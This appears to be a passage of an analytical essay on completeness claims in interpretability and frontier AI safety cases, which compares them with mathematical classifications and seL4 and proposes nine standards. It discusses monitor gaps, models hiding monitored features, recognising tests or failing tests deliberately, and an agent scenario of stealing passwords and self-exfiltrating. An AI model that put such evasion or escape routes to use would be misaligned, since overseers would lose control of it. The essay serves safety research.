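Grosse agreed that finding high-concern features was an open problem and might prove impossible. If no single feature was a reliable enough sign of bad intent, he suggested, researchers could monitor circuits or combinations of features instead. For example, a rule might flag cases where a feature for carrying out a harmful plan is active but features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not.

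Suppose a rule flags signs of sabotage except when the model treats the situation as a story. This would prevent many false alarms from people writing thrillers, but it would also miss sabotage if a model carried out a harmful plan while treating the real situation as a story. Researchers would have to show that the exception never covers real sabotage, which is another claim about every possible input.

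### Whether sabotage needs a known feature

Another reader accepted that researchers might find relevant features but objected that the sketch did not show that those features were necessary. As this reader understood it, the evidence would come from ablation. Researchers would train a model to misbehave and then switch off a feature. If the misbehaviour stopped, they would conclude that the feature had caused it.

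This shows that the feature was needed for one kind of misbehaviour in one model. But the premise requires that no model covered by the safety case can commit any kind of sabotage without a monitored feature. The reader pointed out that sabotage might come from an unknown combination of features, from features researchers had missed, or from mechanisms that are not features at all. The reader also expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, because more capable models can find more ways to commit sabotage.

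In safety-case terms, this is an undercutting defeater, meaning that the ablation results may be correct and still not support the premise. Repeating the experiment would help only if the new cases included different routes to sabotage.

A third participant in the discussion defended a weaker version of the argument. Suppose researchers found a feature that was necessary for every act of sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of misaligned models, and hardly had to use those acts to find it. The participant would then be more than 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model. If the company then shut the model down, the risk would fall at least fivefold. However, the participant doubted that researchers would find such a feature, and worried that it would cause too many false alarms.

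This defence replaces the completeness claim with a detection rate, which is easier to support and can still be valuable. But the 80% can mean two different things. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of activating the feature, the chance of missing all three attempts would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. An incomplete list of features instead leaves a chance that the model has a route to sabotage that bypasses the feature. If that chance is 20%, the chance of missing all three attempts stays at 20%, because the model can use the same route each time.

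The sketch also assumes that the model can't learn to keep its monitored features inactive. One precaution is never to train the model against those features, since that could teach it to hide them. Grosse considered it implausible that a model could work out how to manipulate its own activations without such training, but acknowledged that an actual safety case would have to justify that claim. A reader suggested a simple experiment in which researchers ask a model for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then see whether larger models are better at it.

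### Anthropic's reports on real models

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, a model it had released in May. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they described the existing level of risk and did not argue that this level met a standard set in advance. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

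The team originally planned a different argument. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes its three largely independent pillars: the model would be unable to commit catastrophic sabotage, it would not intend to, and the company would stop it if it tried. The plan was appealing because independent pillars are unlikely to all fail together. If each had a hypothetical 10% chance of failing and the failures were fully independent, all three would fail in only one case in a thousand.

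None of the arguments was strong enough. Models without monitoring could already do "quite scary things", so Bowman could not argue that they were incapable of harm. No leading company had all the infrastructure needed to catch every attempt at harm. The argument about intentions, which might include evidence from interpretability, came closest. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out that some unusual context would push a model out of its normal character and make it misaligned in a single conversation.

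Anthropic (2025) says that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions, but that it may still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. To rule out such actions, Anthropic would have to claim that the model does not take them in any context, which it does not do in the published report.

The report also claims that Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, and that it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on them. Much of the evidence is behavioural. In one test, the model had to complete a harmless task and a secret harmful one without being caught. When it reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task.

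Anthropic names four supports for its overall conclusion: the limits of Opus 4's abilities, the model's lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. None of these is an account of the model's mechanisms. On whether Opus 4 might be pretending to be unreliable, Anthropic says it would hope to rely somewhat more on evidence from inside the model if the company had no experience with similar models. Bowman also recalls that the work revealed places where an interpretability method could make the argument much stronger.

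The report lists pathways to catastrophe rather than features. The nine pathways include tampering with safety research, copying the model's own weights to an outside computer, and sabotaging government decisions. For each one, the team explained in a few pages why the risk was low. According to Bowman, they kept revising the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out these nine would rule out sabotage more broadly.

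The report therefore still depends on a complete list, but one of ways to cause a catastrophe rather than of mechanisms inside the model. This list is more practical than a list of features because outsiders can understand it and propose a tenth pathway without access to the weights. However, nobody has a method for proving that the nine listed pathways are the only ones.

Anthropic asked an internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review the report. METR (2025) saw an unredacted version and could request further information. Both reviewers questioned some of the arguments but agreed with the assessment of the risk. Anthropic found that the report applied to Claude Opus 4.1, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which had shown warning signs that they could recognise when they were being tested.

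Interpretability has a more explicit role in the 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's assessment of the model drew on interpretability, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing. METR's review (2026) lists four general claims that Anthropic made about sabotage. One is that the assessment found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in the model. Another is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment.

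Together, these two claims are meant to make a failure to find something count as evidence that it is absent. The reasoning is sound for a goal that influences much of what the model does, since the assessment would probably find it unless the model actively concealed it. It is weaker for a mechanism that responds only to a rare input, because the mechanism may never act during the assessment. The word "coherent" also excludes many such mechanisms from the claim. Anthropic reports that its staff use Opus 4.6 heavily for programming and generating data, so even a mechanism that rarely acts would have many opportunities to do so.

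### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is the ability to understand and use facts about one's own situation. In outline, the argument is:

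1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, it cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. Barrett and colleagues praise the case for being unusually explicit, but list 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted itself. The list and the rest of the review include all three kinds:

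| Kind | Example from the review |
|---|---|
| Rebutting | Accidents have caused severe harm without any stealth, so the first premise is false as stated |
| Undermining | DeepMind compared the model with very few people, and their results were noisy |
| Undercutting | The model may have failed the tests deliberately, so its failures don't show that it lacks the ability |

The two accidents show that ordinary checks can let through one very harmful change, but both were human mistakes, so they don't show that a misaligned model would find such a change and make it. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a programming error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The reviewers count a financial loss as severe harm only if it exceeds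 $1 billion, so Knight Capital's loss doesn't qualify.

The reviewers' criticism of the tests is stronger. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them depend on whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They judge that the results give moderate support to the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the tested behaviours, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks situational awareness in real use.

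The tests measure what the model did, but the claim is about an ability inside it. A model that understands its situation but doesn't act on that knowledge would get the same result as one that understands nothing. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind did not use interpretability to distinguish these two possibilities, so the safety case does not rely on interpretability.

Interpretability could help here without a complete account. Researchers could show that the test results were unreliable with one well-supported example in which the model represented that it was being tested and this changed its answers. But to show that the model has no situational awareness in any setting, they would again need an exclusion claim.

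DeepMind's first premise is that every route to severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness. This has the same form as the premise in Grosse's sketch, although DeepMind did not claim to have listed the model's mechanisms. The reviewers tested the premise by looking for other routes. In one of their scenarios, a safety researcher runs an agent in a test environment but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent takes passwords and sets itself up on an outside computer. This requires skill at hacking and planning, but the researcher's mistake has already given the agent the access that it would otherwise have needed stealth to get.

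One way to deal with this defeater is to narrow the claim. The reviewers recommend that the top-level claim explicitly refer to harm through scheming in a particular setting. The narrower claim would be easier to defend, but decision-makers would then need separate arguments about the routes to harm it no longer covers.

### OpenAI's layers of protection

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company thinks it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each advance in AI capability brings new complexity.

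In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. For public use, it adds safeguards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

A company that relies on layers of safeguards doesn't have to claim that any one of them catches everything. If its tests miss a dangerous mechanism, an isolated environment may limit the damage, or a monitor may detect the resulting behaviour. But the company does have to argue that the layers won't all fail in the same situation. A model that can recognise tests and evade monitors could defeat two layers at once.

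OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. These are also ways to search for problems rather than to list mechanisms.

Outside experts may give interpretability a larger part in these assessments. In November OpenAI began letting four organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's assessors could provide useful evidence about particular mechanisms long before anyone can give a complete account of a model as large as OpenAI's.

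## What the cases share, where they differ, and the standards they suggest

Group theorists, geometers, interpretability researchers and AI companies have all claimed to have a complete account when they had left something out. People found many of the omissions in similar ways, which suggests what to require of future claims. But neural networks differ from groups and pentagons in ways that limit what any standard can achieve.

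### Eight claims compared

| Claim | Ground | Omission | How people found it | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list of simple groups is complete (1983) | A proof with one unfinished case | Some quasithin subcases | Specialists examined the typescript | 6 years to notice, 21 to repair | Only the proof |
| The same theorem | A wrong value for M₂₂'s multiplier | Some covers of M₂₂ | Specialists revisited the case | 25 years | Only the proof |
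| Walter's list of unbalanced groups is complete (1986) | A published proof | Groups that break one of its assumptions | AI agents had to prove every step | 40 years | Only the proof |
| Eight types of pentagon tile the plane (1968) | An argument too long to publish | Seven types | Others searched without the same assumptions | 7 years to the first, 47 to the last | The list |
| Networks add numbers with the clock algorithm (2023) | Ablation and a well-fitting formula | How the neurons multiply | Another team tried to prove a bound | About a year | The account |
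| Two accounts of group multiplication (2023) | Interventions on the networks | How the neurons work together | A third team compared the accounts | About a year | Both accounts |
| 26 heads choose the right name in GPT-2 (2022) | Ablation | Unidentified components | The same team searched for the worst combinations | None | Nothing yet, as the missing parts are unknown |
| Severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness (2025) | DeepMind's argument | Routes that human mistakes open up | Outside reviewers looked for other routes | Three months of review | The argument |

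The first three rows all concern the classification of finite simple groups, so they count as one example of a list surviving a faulty proof. Kershner's list did not survive, and researchers had to revise their accounts of the arithmetic networks. These cases therefore give little reason to expect that a gap in an argument about a neural network will be harmless.

People rarely found these omissions by using the result. Mathematicians applied the classification to other problems for decades without noticing what was wrong with its proof. Several omissions were found only when someone attempted a stricter task than the original one, such as having a computer check every step of a proof or bounding a network's error without running every input. The amateurs who extended Kershner's list attempted the same task without his assumption about edges.

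Researchers found the omissions in accounts of networks much sooner, but that comparison is biased. The table's claims about networks all date from 2022 or later, so none of those omissions could have taken forty years to find.

### Where the analogy with groups fails

Mathematicians agree on what a finite simple group is, but interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of a mechanism. Hu and colleagues describe several candidates for the basic unit, including neurons, features, circuits and patterns of activity across many neurons, and recommend treating the choice as a hypothesis to test. How important a component appears can also depend on the experiment. In one of their neuroscience examples, temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but finches that lose the region permanently soon sing normally again. The temporary intervention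 also disturbs other regions, so on its own it would exaggerate the region's role.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by naming a unit in the claim. For example, "no mechanism" might become "no set of up to three attention heads". They can also make a claim that doesn't need a unit, as compact proofs do when they bound the effect of everything an account omits. Stable units may also exist at a higher level. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while its components changed. But none of this provides a definition of deception, so the objection still applies to the claims that matter most for safety.

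Another difference is that a group is either on the list or not, whereas an account of a network can be more or less accurate. Sun and Toneva note that a yes-or-no definition of a correct explanation misses differences in quality or completeness. But an approximate account can support an exact conclusion if its error is small enough, as the ρ-set account does for many answers of the group multiplication networks.

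*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test. It uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that helps people understand something even though it isn't strictly true. Anyone who relies on one in a safety case would have to show that it is "true enough" for the decision.

The Monster will never change, but developers often modify and replace language models, and further training can add or remove mechanisms. A claim about a network therefore has to name the exact version. If researchers need a year to write an account of a model that is in use for six months, the model will be out of use before they finish. They could save time by reusing parts of an earlier account, but they would have to check that those parts still apply.

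Finally, a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that does not arise with groups. This affects behavioural tests and tools that analyse activity recorded during tests, but not arguments based only on the weights, because the weights are the same in a test as in ordinary use. Researchers can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. But to be sure the suppression worked, they would have to know that they had found all the signs, which is another completeness claim.

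### Nine standards for a completeness claim

The following nine standards are a new proposal based on these cases, and nobody has tried them in practice.

| Standard | What it requires | A case that motivates it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement and scope | Name the model version, inputs, behaviours, kinds of mechanism and type of ablation | The GPT-2 circuit scored below 0% or above 100% depending on the ablation |
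| Exhaustive case division | Show that every possibility belongs to a listed case | The covers of M₂₂ were missing from the list of cases |
| Declared outside assumptions | List every premise, result and tool that the argument takes for granted | Kershner did not state his assumption about edges |
| No unpublished work | Let anyone read every step and its evidence | Few people had Mason's typescript |
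| Bounded residual | Prove a limit on what the unexplained part can do | The last few per cent of a "pizza" network contained a mechanism |
| Measured miss rates | Plant known mechanisms to test any search that the claim relies on | Anthropic's auditor missed three of ten planted behaviours |
| Independent second derivation | Have other people reach the result by a different method | Both generations of the classification use the same quasithin proof |
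| Machine checking and human review | Have a computer check the steps and people check the definitions | Walter's false step lasted forty years |
| Public errata list | Name the maintainers and say what would make them withdraw the claim | A multiplier corrected in 1979 still affected the proof in 2008 |

Barez and colleagues give a good example of an exact statement. Researchers could report that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of importance scores, rather than that none exists. Readers would then know that nobody had examined the other 90%.

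The bounded residual is harder to provide. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the field has no accepted metrics for completeness. Barez and colleagues have since proposed several, including the share of inputs on which the identified components have a meaningful effect. This share is useful, but it doesn't bound the effect of components that haven't been identified. If one identified component has a meaningful effect on every input, the share is 100%, even if ten undiscovered components also contribute.

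A claim's grade is the number of standards it meets in full, from 0 to 9. Whatever its grade, a claim should be called a search report unless it has an exact statement, an exhaustive case division and a bounded residual, because without all three it covers only the places people looked. Anyone who makes a claim should publish the standards it doesn't meet next to its grade.

### The call for auditable interpretability

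The dispute over group multiplication also motivated *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a public platform where researchers can share criticism, replications and negative results, and develop guidelines from them. In the paper's ten-step sample audit, auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and data, check the experimental method, reproduce some of the results, and vary the measures and prompts. They then look for redundant components and document the study's limitations.

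In a hypothetical example, a hospital model labels descriptions of possible heart attacks as urgent. A study identifies the components responsible by measuring how much each one raises the probability of the label "urgent". Auditors can reproduce the results, but the measure is misleading. Suppose a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% and that of "not urgent" from 20% to 40%. The component appears important, although "not urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent". When the auditors measure how each component changes the score of "urgent" relative to "not urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or favor "not urgent", so the auditors reject the study's conclusion.

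This checklist would improve many studies, but it doesn't test completeness well. Its sample criteria for a circuit are that the circuit preserves the behaviour, that changes outside it don't affect the behaviour, that it has no unnecessary parts, and that the results hold on different data. The 13-head version of the GPT-2 circuit preserved the behaviour better than the 26-head version, but was much less complete on the easier tests. Auditors could find missing heads by testing changes outside the circuit, but only if they tried the right combinations.

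Lan and colleagues also propose software that records which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone disproves an assumption, the software would warn everyone following a claim that relies on it. This could have shortened the delay over M₂₂ if someone had recorded which arguments used the wrong multiplier.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who make a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. One common assumption is that a circuit includes every causal pathway. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the coders saw only those papers' titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed a discussion in the main text. They also record no attempt at falsification in the GPT-2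 study, even though Wang's team searched for combinations that would break its circuit and published the failures.

Disclosure alone would not show what a component does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a role to an attention head just because the behaviour depends on the head and researchers can read the relevant information from it. Researchers also need interventions designed to test that role.

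### Safety cases that change with the model

Several proposals address what happens after a company has made its claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for research on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on AI alignment safety cases for neglecting this period, and recalls an older complaint about "safety case shelf-ware", documents that nobody consults once the system is in use.

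A dynamic safety case is one that its owners revise as the system changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a template in which the main claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Three kinds of evidence support it:

- a formal procedure for making changes and undoing them;
- tests that show no statistically significant deterioration from the previous version or another system;
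- safety indicators that stay within limits agreed in advance.

The template suits AI systems because a company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. But the second kind of evidence can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a system fails on 1% of tasks, and each update raises the failure rate by a tenth. In 1,000 tests, the first update would raise the expected number of failures from 10 to 11, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. After ten such updates, the failure rate would be 2.6%. Comparing every version with the original as well as with its predecessor would reveal the trend.

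These tests also can't detect a new mechanism that none of the test tasks activates. A completeness claim should therefore not be applied to an updated model until someone has checked the new weights. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to a system in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders, but that example uses a different template, so it doesn't show how well this template works.

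The people who maintain a claim may not be the ones who made it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes short, structured records of possible defeaters, with the relevant context and planned responses. It recommends them first for systems that one team develops and another maintains. A similar record of the missing subcases and lemmas would have helped anyone who inherited Mason's typescript.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

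The most useful precedent for declaring assumptions comes from outside AI. seL4 is a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. (It is unrelated to the kernel in Lean.) On some processors, its developers have proved that the code the machine runs implements the kernel's specification "and nothing more". That phrase is an exclusion claim, which means it rules out any behaviour the specification doesn't describe.

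The proof has always had exceptions. Klein (2009) lists the compiler (which translates a program into instructions the processor can run), assembly code, startup code, cache management and the hardware, and adds that "we prove everything else". The developers later found a way to verify the compiler's output on some processors, so users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler.

The current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, has seven entries, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The list greatly reduces what people have to examine to trust the system. But for one part of the argument about memory, the developers had to identify the necessary conditions themselves, and they warn in the list that their "machine-checked proof doesn't force us to be complete at this point".

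Recent faults in seL4 show why the list matters. The July release (seL4, 2026) fixed three security faults. Two of them also affected verified configurations, because they were in code that the proofs assumed was correct. One of these two let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system, and it had been present in every earlier version for the affected processors. Declaring assumptions shows people where to look for errors, but the assumptions still need to be checked.

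The release notes would also be a good model for an errata list. For each security fault, they give the affected versions and configurations, what an attacker would need, and how serious the consequences are. The code repository for seL4 directs anyone who finds another vulnerability to a disclosure policy. Andronick reminds users in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that "verified" does not mean "free of bugs", and that they must still design and start their own systems correctly.

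The seL4 developers had a specification to compare the code with, but nobody has a specification of everything a language model should do. The project also warns that, even for a kernel, proofs establish what people have stated, which may not be what they meant.

### Two specimen claims

The first example concerns one of the networks that Wu's team trained to multiply rearrangements of five objects. If their program certified 14,300 of the 14,400 possible pairs, a careful claim would be: "In the network with these weights, nothing that the ρ-set account omits changes the answer on any of these 14,300 pairs."

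The second case concerns a hypothetical frontier model. Nobody can evaluate the claim "this model has no mechanism for sabotage" until someone defines "mechanism" and "sabotage". A more modest claim might be: "Two teams using different methods searched this version of the model for six defined kinds of sabotage in programming tasks and found none. In earlier searches with the same methods, they found 54 of 60 planted mechanisms of these kinds." In this hypothetical, the company lists its assumptions and maintains an errata list, but keeps the model's weights and most of the audit records secret.

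The table grades both specimens, along with the classification of finite simple groups at two dates.

| Standard | Classification, 1983 | Classification, 2026 | Small network | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement and scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exhaustive case division | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Declared outside assumptions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No unpublished work | No | Yes | Yes | No |
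| Bounded residual | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measured miss rates | No | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Independent second derivation | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Machine checking and human review | No | Partly | No | No |
| Public errata list | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| **Grade** | **1** | **6** | **6** | **5** |

"Not needed" counts as meeting the standard, because claims marked this way do not rely on a search. In 1983 the quasithin case still relied on one, because it had no finished proof. Several of the standards come from the 1983 case, so its low grade is not evidence that they work. A fair test would apply the standards to new claims and see which of those claims people later have to correct.

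The classification still falls short of 9 because the second-generation proof is unfinished and shares parts with the first, the formal definitions need more human review, and the corrections are spread over separate lists.

The small network's case division is exhaustive because every pair is either certified or on the list of 100 exceptions. Researchers could check the network's answers on the exceptions by running it, but this would not show that the account explains those answers. To raise the grade to 9, another team would have to derive the bound differently, someone would have to formalise the argument behind the program and check its definitions, and the authors would have to set up an errata list. All of this seems feasible for such a small network.

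The frontier claim is only a search report, but it can still be useful. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model contained one of the six kinds of sabotage. If the teams miss 10% of such models and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing reduces the chance to

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. With only 60 planted mechanisms, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 20%, which would leave a 2% chance. If natural mechanisms are harder to find and the teams miss half of them, the chance is still about 5%. The company would have to decide whether that is acceptable given the harm that sabotage could do.

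The grades of 5 and 6 look similar, but the claims are very different. A grade measures how well a claim is supported, not how much it rules out. A developer can therefore raise a grade by claiming less, so readers should check the claim as well as the grade.

### Whether the standards are attainable

A critic could object that no frontier model will meet these standards, since verification has taken a lot of work even for small programs. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that verifying it took about 22 person-years. At that rate, roughly 400 lines per person per year, a million-line program would take 2,500 person-years.

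AI has since made formal proofs much faster to write, as Axiom's 24-day project shows. For claims about deception or sabotage, the lack of exact definitions may now be a greater obstacle than writing the proofs.

Some of the standards are much easier to meet than others. Any team can state its claim exactly, declare the assumptions it knows about and maintain an errata list. Asking for a published proof of every case would have exposed the quasithin gap in 1983. The ban on unpublished work is harder to meet for a frontier model, because companies have commercial and security reasons to keep some evidence secret. Letting outside reviewers see that evidence, as Anthropic did with METR, is a partial substitute. A company that can't bound the residual should say so and rely on other protections, such as containment and monitoring.

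Lan and colleagues think guidelines for general approaches such as circuit discovery will remain useful even as individual tools come and go. This is their answer to a related objection, that interpretability changes too quickly for any standards to last. Most of the nine standards also apply to a list of pentagons, so they depend even less on particular tools than such guidelines do.

### Whether they invite false confidence

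The more serious objection is that a high grade could reassure people who don't understand what it means. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". Hu and colleagues also prefer principles to a fixed checklist, with researchers returning to the principles as evidence accumulates. A company under pressure to release a model might choose the easiest mechanisms to plant, or write a long list of assumptions that nobody reads.

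AI makes this worse because it can produce a convincing safety case faster than anyone can understand it. Barrett and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to record what they don't understand about a system and whether those gaps matter. Decision-makers would also have to show they can explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions, and challenge it. The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument about the dangers of superintelligence, but has not yet tested whether it reveals how well real decision-makers understand a case.

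Reporting the unmet standards and refusing to describe a search report as a proof of absence would reduce the risk of false confidence. Setting conditions for withdrawal would also help, because the maintainers would commit to acting on a counterexample before anyone knew how inconvenient it would be. These measures can't prevent misuse, but doing without standards carries the same risk. For example, Gorenstein announced a complete proof in 1983 without any grade to support him, and most mathematicians outside the field had little reason to doubt it.

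The standards come from a small number of known mistakes, and nobody has shown that these include every way a completeness claim can go wrong. The standards could also fail in a way that none of these cases has revealed, so they need their own errata list.
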